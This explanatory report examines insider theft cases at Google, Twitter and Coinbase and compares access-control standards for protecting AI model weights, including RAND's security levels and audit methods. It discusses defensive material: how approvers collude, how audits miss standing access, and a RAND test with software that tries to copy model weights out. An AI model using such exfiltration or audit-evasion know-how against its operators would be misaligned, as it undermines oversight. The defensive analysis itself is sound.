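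Google already recorded employees' file transfers, required two-factor authentication, checked each device, and used software and analysts to look for suspicious activity. But it apparently didn't notice Ding until December 2, 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work. On December 8, he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all his copies. He did not mention the files he had uploaded earlier.

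Google searched the rest of his network history around December 29, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a startup's chief executive. By then, the first upload was 19 months old and the last of the original series was almost eight months old. A company that kept logs for only 30 days, the default in Microsoft's PIM, would have found none of these uploads.

The three-week gap between the statement and the search may have given Ding time to download the stolen files to his own computer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he did this less than two weeks before he resigned. The indictment dates his resignation email to December 26, so he must have downloaded the files after signing the statement. If Google had searched his full history on December 8, it might have found the theft before the download.

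JIT elevation would probably have done little to stop Ding. He took files slowly and had a continuing need for technical documents, so he could have copied some during each grant. An approver would have seen an engineer asking for material about his own field. A narrower grant could have helped more. Ding worked on software for GPUs, the general-purpose chips that Google buys, but he also took the internal specifications of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Google could perhaps have kept those specifications from him without hindering his work.

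It is also unclear how restricted the documents were. According to the indictment, only employees with relevant duties could open the trade secrets. Ding's lawyers said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Both statements could be true if they refer to different documents. An approval rule protects only what a company chooses to restrict, so if the defence is right, JIT elevation for Google's production systems would not have covered much of what Ding took.

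In January 2026, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but found that the evidence supported the trade-secret convictions, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. On September 1, he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

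### A Twitter manager and Coinbase's support agents

Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa from 2013 to 2015. Prosecutors said he gave a Saudi official confidential information about two dissidents who used Twitter, in exchange for a $42,000 watch and two payments of $100,000. In 2022, a jury convicted him of charges including fraud and acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

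The Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* reports that the court threw out one count in June 2026 because prosecutors had tried it in the wrong state. The count concerned a fake invoice the former employee had made to explain the payments. The ruling left his other convictions in place. Coverage of the appeal doesn't explain which Twitter systems he used or what first exposed him.

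The buyer wanted information about only two people, so this theft could have taken minutes. A two-hour access grant would have been long enough, and no practical limit on the number of records would have stopped it. The harm was still serious. According to The National Law Review's *SCOTUS- Venue in White-Collar Case Tied to Proscribed Conduct, Not Intended Effects*, testimony at sentencing revealed that at least one dissident had been detained and tortured because of his posts.

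Twitter might have prevented the theft by asking whether a partnerships manager needed confidential information about those users. If he sometimes did, it could have required him to link each lookup to a request from that user. An approver from outside his team might then have questioned why he needed to look up a dissident's account for a media partnership.

In May 2025, Coinbase announced that criminals had bribed a group of overseas support agents to steal customer data, planning to use it to trick the customers. The criminals also demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests. TechRadar's *Coinbase reveals insider breach did take place, customer info compromised* (2026) says the incident cost the company $400 million. Coinbase said the agents took no passwords, private keys or funds.

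These facts come mostly from Coinbase's own statement, which TechRadar quotes without saying how long the agents were stealing data or how the company found out. A lawsuit accuses TaskUs, which supplied support staff, of failing to protect the customers' information. Perera (2026), in *TaskUs Trims Claims From Coinbase Breach Suit*, reports that a judge dismissed some of the claims in July 2026. The ruling did not decide whether the remaining allegations were true.

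As with Twitter's support tools, making access expire would have done almost nothing to prevent the theft. Requiring approval for every record would have slowed service, and an approver in the same office might also have taken a bribe. Tying access to a customer's request for help would have limited the thieves to customers who contacted support. But if ten bribed agents each dealt with forty customers a day, they could still have photographed 400 records a day without opening any that their work didn't require.

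The table compares the three cases. The judgments assume that the insiders would not have changed their methods.

| | Ding, Google | Abouammo, Twitter | Support agents, Coinbase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Technical documents related to his work | Confidential user information | Customer support systems |
| Duration | About a year of uploads, then another seven months later | Sometime during his employment from 2013 to 2015 | Not stated |
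| What exposed it | A later upload, then news of his startup | Not stated | Not stated |
| Expiry | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Second approver | Might have delayed him if he had to request documents individually | Might have prevented it if the approver asked about the dissidents | Might have reduced the loss if the approver worked elsewhere |
| Narrower access | Would probably have reduced the loss | Would have prevented it if his job didn't require the data | Would have reduced the loss |
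| Recording | Documented the theft but didn't stop it | Could have documented the lookups | Could have identified the agents |

### How approvers lose their independence

None of these cases documents a requester and an approver conspiring over an access request, so they don't show how often that happens. This would be hard to detect from the access log, because the request and the approval would both be genuine. Investigators would need other evidence, such as a payment or a message.

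The Ding case shows how easily one employee can help another get around a control. On December 4, 6 and 8, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his office in the United States. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for the scans so that he would appear to be at work. Prosecutors said the colleague was one of Ding's former interns. The indictment charges only Ding, and the colleague may have thought the scans were a harmless favour.

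Ding's former seniority may have made the favour harder to refuse. Access approvals can involve similar pressure. A junior engineer may hesitate to reject a request from someone who will decide on their promotion. A manager can also be too lenient with a subordinate, because delaying the subordinate's work delays the manager's own project.

Friendship creates a different problem, because Ruth may feel accused if Daniel asks why she needs an entire checkpoint. He probably also thinks he knows her well enough not to ask. His trust may be justified, but then his approval mainly reflects his opinion of Ruth, and the company learns little from it about this particular request.

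Ruth may also approve Daniel's requests. If he questions hers, she can question his, and both will wait longer. They can settle into approving everything without ever discussing it. The log would show two people approving each request, although neither was really checking the other. The rule would then fail even if neither would ever take a bribe, so the earlier calculation of how many colleagues might collude understates the risk.

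A company can look for this in its records. At 0.75 grants a week, Ruth receives about 39 a year. If the system picked one of twenty approvers at random each time, Daniel would approve about two of them. If Ruth chose her approver and Daniel approved 25, the company should check a sample of those requests. Daniel may work the same hours as Ruth or know the most about checkpoints, so the number alone is not evidence of misconduct.

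The second approver should report to a different manager and have no stake in Ruth's deadline. That approver may know less about her research, so the company could divide the work. Daniel would confirm that the task requires the checkpoint, and the approver from another department would check how much data Ruth wanted, where it would go and whether she could use a safer tool. The second approver must also be able to refuse without permission from Ruth's manager.

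Outsourced work needs the same separation. If a supplier's agent wants to open an unusual customer record, an employee of the client company could approve it. Someone who had bribed several agents in one office would then also have to recruit an employee of the client company. Requiring this approval would be too slow for ordinary support calls, but it could work for sensitive customers or large numbers of records.

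### Controls that still apply to an authorized insider

The most reliable protection is to let people do their work without giving them the asset. A safe proxy for checkpoints would protect the weights even if Daniel were Ruth's accomplice, as long as neither could change the proxy or reconstruct the weights from its output.

Support systems can do something similar. To confirm a caller's date of birth, an agent could type in the date the caller gives, and the system could show only whether it matches. A bribed agent would then have no list of birth dates to photograph. TechRadar describes screenshots, allegedly of Coinbase's support interface, that showed birth dates, identity information, wallet balances and transactions. An agent handling a forgotten password shouldn't need to see all of these.

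Ding's access was harder to restrict because engineers have to read design documents to use them, and anyone who can read a document can retype it or photograph the screen. Limiting his access to smaller collections of documents would still have reduced what he could take.

Limits on copying should fit both the asset and the job. For documents, comparing the number an employee opens with the number opened by colleagues doing similar work would be more useful than limiting outgoing data. Google's monitoring might have had trouble matching the PDFs Ding uploaded to the original documents, because he had passed the text through another application. But he had to open the originals first, and counting how many he opened might have exposed him. Such a count could also have raised false alarms about engineers learning a new system.

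Independent monitoring needs evidence that the insider can't control. Google had such evidence in its camera footage, which showed another employee scanning Ding's badge. Its network was also supposed to send an alert if an employee's badge and login appeared in different places. The indictment doesn't say whether it sent one in December. Google investigators reviewed the footage around December 29, more than three weeks after the first scan.

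In a separate, much smaller case, Coinbase said its security team had detected a contractor who improperly accessed about 30 customers' information, and the company dismissed the contractor. This suggests that monitoring can catch an individual before the losses become large, though Coinbase did not disclose how it detected the contractor or how long that took.

When monitoring finds a suspicious transfer, the company should suspend the person's access to sensitive material and search their full history before accepting an explanation. Ding signed a statement making Google a promise about files that Google had not yet identified. Investigators should not need approval from the employee's manager to order the search, because the manager may be a friend or may have approved the access.

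### Deterrence and prosecution

Recording access requests can be useful even if approvers rarely refuse them, because an insider who has to give a false reason leaves evidence that is hard to explain away. If Ding had needed to justify opening each group of documents, investigators could have compared his reasons with his assigned work. His claim that he was collecting evidence of his own achievements would have been harder to defend if he had given Google a different reason each time.

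The records can also help a company prove that it protected its secrets. US trade secret law requires reasonable measures to keep information secret, and Ding's lawyers argued that Google had failed to take them. The jury convicted him anyway, but a log showing that only a few people could obtain each document would have weakened that argument. In a motion quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026), the defence also claimed that the jury had found 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets unproven. Better access records might have helped prove some of these, but the jury may have rejected them for other reasons.

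An access log is much weaker evidence of whom an insider wanted to help than of which files he opened. Judge Chhabria threw out the economic espionage counts against former Google engineer Ding because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that the evidence merely suggested that, by late 2023, Ding wanted to make money from that government. A record of every file Ding opened in 2022 would not have shown that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit it.

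It is hard to tell how much logging deters theft, because the people it deterred don't appear in court. Ding went ahead with the theft at a company that logged employees' transfers, and prosecutors said his method helped him avoid detection. The hospital surveys that Hystad cites suggest logging can change behaviour, but they concern people who were trying to do their jobs. Someone who expects a large reward may accept more risk.

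Punishment can also come late and fall well below the legal maximum. Ding faced up to ten years for each trade secret count and received less than one year in total, more than four years after his first upload. Chhabria said the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect the seriousness of the crime. A potential thief might weigh Ding's sentence against the prospect of a well-paid job and a share in a startup.

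Deterrence also depends on being able to reach the thief. Ding had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7, 2024. Google collected his laptop and phone on January 4, and the FBI searched his home on January 6. If Google had found the old uploads a week or two later, it would still have had the log, but he might already have been in China with the files.

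## What standards and regulators require

US trade secret law requires reasonable measures but doesn't specify temporary access or a second approver. Other documents are more specific. Some are laws, others bind a company only if it has agreed to them in a contract or wants a certificate, and many are only recommendations.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of controls called *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Federal agencies must use it, and cloud companies that want to sell to those agencies must meet a selection of its controls under a programme called FedRAMP. The catalogue is only advice for Ruth's company, which has no government customers.

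### NIST's controls and the blanks in them

NIST sorts many of its controls into low, moderate and high baselines, and FedRAMP builds its own baselines from these. The moderate and high baselines include least privilege and separation of duties. Separation of duties means, for example, that the person who administers access should not also audit it. Neither control limits how long access lasts or requires a second person to approve each request. A company could give an employee whose job is to debug checkpoints permanent access to them and still satisfy both controls.

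The requirement closest to a time limit applies to temporary and emergency accounts. According to SIMP's *NIST 800-53 Rev4*, a software project's copy of the previous edition, a system in the moderate or high baseline must automatically remove or disable these accounts after a set period. The organisation chooses the period, so a year could qualify. The rule covers only these accounts, so it doesn't make an ordinary employee's permanent rights expire.

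This rule does not necessarily conflict with Microsoft's advice to keep emergency accounts permanently active, because NIST's current edition treats accounts meant for network outages as "accounts of last resort", which stay available.

NIST does have controls that require dual authorization:

- The access control in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, an online copy, reads "Enforce dual authorization for", followed by a blank where the organisation lists commands or other actions.
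- The control in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization* covers changes to selected parts of a system. Two qualified people must approve and implement each change.
- Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, a security company's copy of older wording, covers moving or deleting audit records.

All three are optional enhancements that NIST leaves out of its baselines. A company that meets the high baseline may therefore still let one person grant access alone.

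What an organization writes in the blanks matters as much as which control it chooses. Ruth's company could adopt the first control, list only "deleting a production database" in the blank, and comply fully, even though one person could still read every checkpoint. Continuum GRC, a compliance company, advises that "organization defined" in FedRAMP documents makes the cloud provider responsible unless the documents indicate otherwise. A customer can find out what a provider's controls cover by asking how it filled in the blanks.

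NIST's guidance on these controls suggests rotating approvers to reduce collusion, and considering the risks of requiring approval when safety depends on an immediate response. The control on system changes also requires both people to have the skill to judge whether a change is correct. The US Defense Department now requires the same of digital escorts.

A separate NIST document adds requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e* lists one as "Employ dual authorization to execute critical or sensitive system and organizational operations". The requirement applies if the government includes it in the contract. The contractor has to decide which operations are critical or sensitive, and whether reading a file counts as an operation.

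### Payment cards, certificates and federal cloud accounts

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, applies to shops and payment companies through their contracts. It requires least privilege, approval of each person's privileges and a review of access at least every six months. Time limits apply in narrower cases. A company may enable a supplier's account for remote access only while the supplier needs it, and staff may use a shared account only in exceptional circumstances, for a limited time and with management's approval. An employee's own administrator account, however, can remain privileged between reviews.

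Companies can be certified against ISO 27001, an international standard. Its list of controls includes restricting and managing privileged access and separating conflicting duties. A company can leave out a listed control if it justifies the omission in writing. The companion guidance, ISO 27002, suggests granting privileged access only for as long as a task takes, but certification doesn't require this.

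CISA comes much closer to requiring zero standing privilege. Its configuration baseline for Microsoft's Entra service forbids permanent active assignments to highly privileged roles, with exceptions that include emergency accounts. It also requires approval before anyone activates the Global Administrator role. A December 2024 directive required federal civilian agencies to adopt CISA's cloud baselines. Private companies can use the same settings voluntarily. Software can check many of the settings because the baseline specifies them exactly.

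### RAND's five levels for model weights

None of these documents was written for model weights. RAND (2024) proposes five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger attacker than the last. It describes them as a rough guide rather than a standard or compliance regime, so no company can be certified at a level.

**Level 1** is meant to stop amateur attackers. The company gives access only to relevant groups of employees, through a few predefined roles, and logs which account opened the weights and when. Everyone in those groups can have permanent access.

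**Level 2** is meant to stop professional attackers who choose easy targets. Everyone who interacts with the weights must use a hardware security key, either each time or whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since they last used it. A thief with a stolen session would have much less time than the ten minutes Microsoft's system allows for activating further roles. The company must also frequently remove permissions that people no longer need. But the whole relevant development team can still have access, and RAND warns that this level does not address insiders.

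**Level 3** is meant to protect against criminal groups and insiders. RAND's rule is "No one has persistent access", and people must renew their permissions periodically. RAND gives no interval, so a company could renew them once a year and still claim to comply. Security staff must review sensitive actions before they go ahead. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy of the weights.

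RAND also wants to stop even authorized researchers from reading the weights directly. Instead, they could use functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, run any code on a server that limits data output, or work freely on an isolated computer in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND would allow at most 100 people to use the output-limited server, 50 to use the isolated network and 20 to make copies. It points out that many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging and for studying how models work, meet none of these conditions. Ruth's two-hour grant also meets none of them, because it lets her machine read the whole checkpoint.

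For the output-limited server, RAND suggests that each researcher could receive a quota of one gigabyte a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to remove Ruth's one-terabyte checkpoint. If the thief could first compress it to 63 gigabytes, at the ratio that Brown and colleagues achieved on a much smaller model, the theft would take just over five years with one account, or less than six weeks with all 50.

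RAND's other example limits the server's total output to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. The two examples conflict, because 50 full quotas would add up to 60% of the checkpoint in a year. The total limit is safer to enforce because it holds however many accounts a thief controls. At 1% a year, the compressed copy would take more than six years to extract.

**Level 4** is meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers. Hardware must limit the output of every connection to the stored weights, so that the yearly total is no more than perhaps 5% of the weights' size. Changes to the code that controls access must wait at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight. Guards and entry systems must also prevent one or two people from reaching the machines without further approval. This is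 one of the few rules in these documents that cover an insider with an accomplice.

**Level 5** is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, and RAND says it is not currently possible to achieve. Nobody may interact with the system alone, and requests for access can't be escalated. A lost encryption key can't be recovered, so losing the key means losing the data. RAND would keep the security rules in force even if the system were down. HIPAA's emergency access rule, by contrast, requires US hospitals to have a way to get necessary patient data in an emergency.

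RAND's experts largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought level 3 would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some considered limits on output extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The numbers in levels 3 to 5 are therefore better used as a starting point for a company's own calculations than as thresholds.

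### RAND's later work

The 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extends the five levels to the know-how behind a model and is more explicit about JIT elevation. At level 3, administrators of systems that hold this know-how receive short-lived credentials tied to a specific reason, such as a ticket. When the credentials expire, the company must remove the privileges from all relevant systems, which would rule out the sessions that can outlast a grant in AWS. Administrators do routine work from low-privilege accounts and switch to a privileged account only for a defined task, a practice the report calls privilege bracketing.

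At level 4, nobody can open the most sensitive material alone. People in powerful roles must also take holidays and rotate duties, so that someone else does their work for a while and may notice misuse. This could break up a pair like Ruth and Daniel, who might otherwise approve each other's requests for years. At level 5, two people must handle any physical transfer of data between separated groups.

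RAND's much more general *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) recommends controls for AI systems of every kind, based on a user's answers about their own system. RAND says it doesn't replace compliance frameworks. For model weights, it recommends encryption and restricting access to authorized people according to their roles and privileges, but it doesn't list an expiry time for that access or a second approver.

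RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, which covers the design phase, recommends giving people access to sensitive data only as needed. It sets a 90-day period for keeping camera footage and entry logs, but no limit on how long a person may keep access. A company could follow these controls closely and still be at level 1 or 2 of RAND's own security scale for model weights.

### Laws on AI developers

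The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, but it doesn't define "adequate" in terms of access grants. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers who sign it agree to authorize specific people and software to reach unreleased weights, enforce this with multifactor authentication and review the list at least every six months. They may use other measures that achieve the same aims. Under these terms, someone could keep standing access for years, as long as each review found that they still needed it.

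California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against theft by insiders and outsiders. The law leaves the choice of controls to the developer. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on safety plans that developers write themselves.

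This approach can turn a company's promise into a legal duty, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. If a developer commits in its framework to having two people approve every grant of access to model weights, a regulator can ask for the records. OpenAI lists multi-party approval in its framework only as an example of its controls, so that approval would be harder to enforce.

The table compares the main requirements.

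| Document | Force | Time limit on access | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST: least privilege and separation of duties | Binding on US agencies; a contract condition for their cloud suppliers | No | No |
| NIST: temporary and emergency accounts | Same, in the moderate and high baselines | Yes, for those accounts only | No |
| NIST: dual authorization | Optional, outside the baselines | No | Yes, for actions the organisation lists |
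| NIST: extra requirement for contractors | Contract condition | No | Yes, for critical or sensitive operations |
| PCI DSS | Contract condition | For suppliers' remote access and shared accounts | Approval of privileges, not of each use |
| ISO 27001 | Certifiable standard | Only in the companion guidance | No, but conflicting duties must be separate |
| CISA's Entra baseline | Binding on federal civilian agencies | Yes, for highly privileged roles | Yes, to activate Global Administrator |
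| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with a law | Review every six months | Not specified for access to weights |
| California's act | Law | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Whatever the developer's framework promises |
| RAND, levels 1 and 2 | Voluntary | No | No |
| RAND, level 3 | Voluntary | Yes, but with no set length | Yes, for code changes and full copies; security staff review other sensitive actions |
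| RAND, levels 4 and 5 | Voluntary | Same as level 3 | Also for physical access; at level 5, for all work on the system |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, levels 3 and 4 | Voluntary | Yes, for administrators | From level 4, for the most sensitive material |
| Hodgson and colleagues | Voluntary | No | No |

### How a company can pass an audit and keep standing access

Auditors generally read a company's policies, interview its staff and test a sample of its records. Suppose an auditor visits Ruth's company, whose policy says all access to checkpoints is temporary. The auditor picks 25 of the year's 1,560 access grants. Each one has a ticket, a colleague's approval and an expiry time, so the company passes.

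Suppose an engineer who changed teams two years ago still has permanent access. That access never produced a request, so it isn't among the 1,560 grants, and the auditor would miss it even after checking all of them. The sample shows that people who used the approval system followed its rules, but not that everyone had to use it.

The auditor could instead sample checkpoint reads from the storage log and ask for the grant that matches each one. If the forgotten account made 2% of the reads, a random sample of 25 would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. Software that compared every read with the list of grants would find all of that account's reads, if the company had logs of reads for the whole year.

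Neither method finds an account that nobody has used. To find one, the auditor needs a list of everyone who can open the files now, including through groups, and should take it directly from the storage system rather than from the team under review. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend a similar check at level 3, where the company regularly compares its lists of authorized people with the actual settings. At level 4, independent assessors also look for "shadow access paths", which are routes missing from the official list.

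An audit can also miss permanent rights if the auditor checks permissions on a single day that the company knows in advance. An administrator can remove the rights the day before and restore them the day after. A tamper-proof log of permission changes would reveal both.

Companies also reuse evidence from one audit in another, which saves work but can make them overlook differences between requirements. The Art of Service links NIST's dual authorization requirement for contractors to 33 controls in 17 other frameworks, and suggests starting with the evidence a company has already collected for them. One of the linked controls is about avoiding standing access. Evidence that Ruth's access expires after two hours would satisfy that control, but it wouldn't show that a second person approved the access.

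A more demanding test is to try to steal the weights. At level 3, RAND would give an outside team of skilled attackers an employee's login, the system's design and its code, to see what an insider could do. The team would test each layer of defence separately, and the whole system would fail if any layer did. At level 4, the company would also install software that sits next to the weights and continually tries to copy itself and contact a server on the internet. A team would also start from the machines that hold the weights and look for ways to get data out. A company could fail such a test because of a forgotten account or an open connection, even if every ticket was in order.
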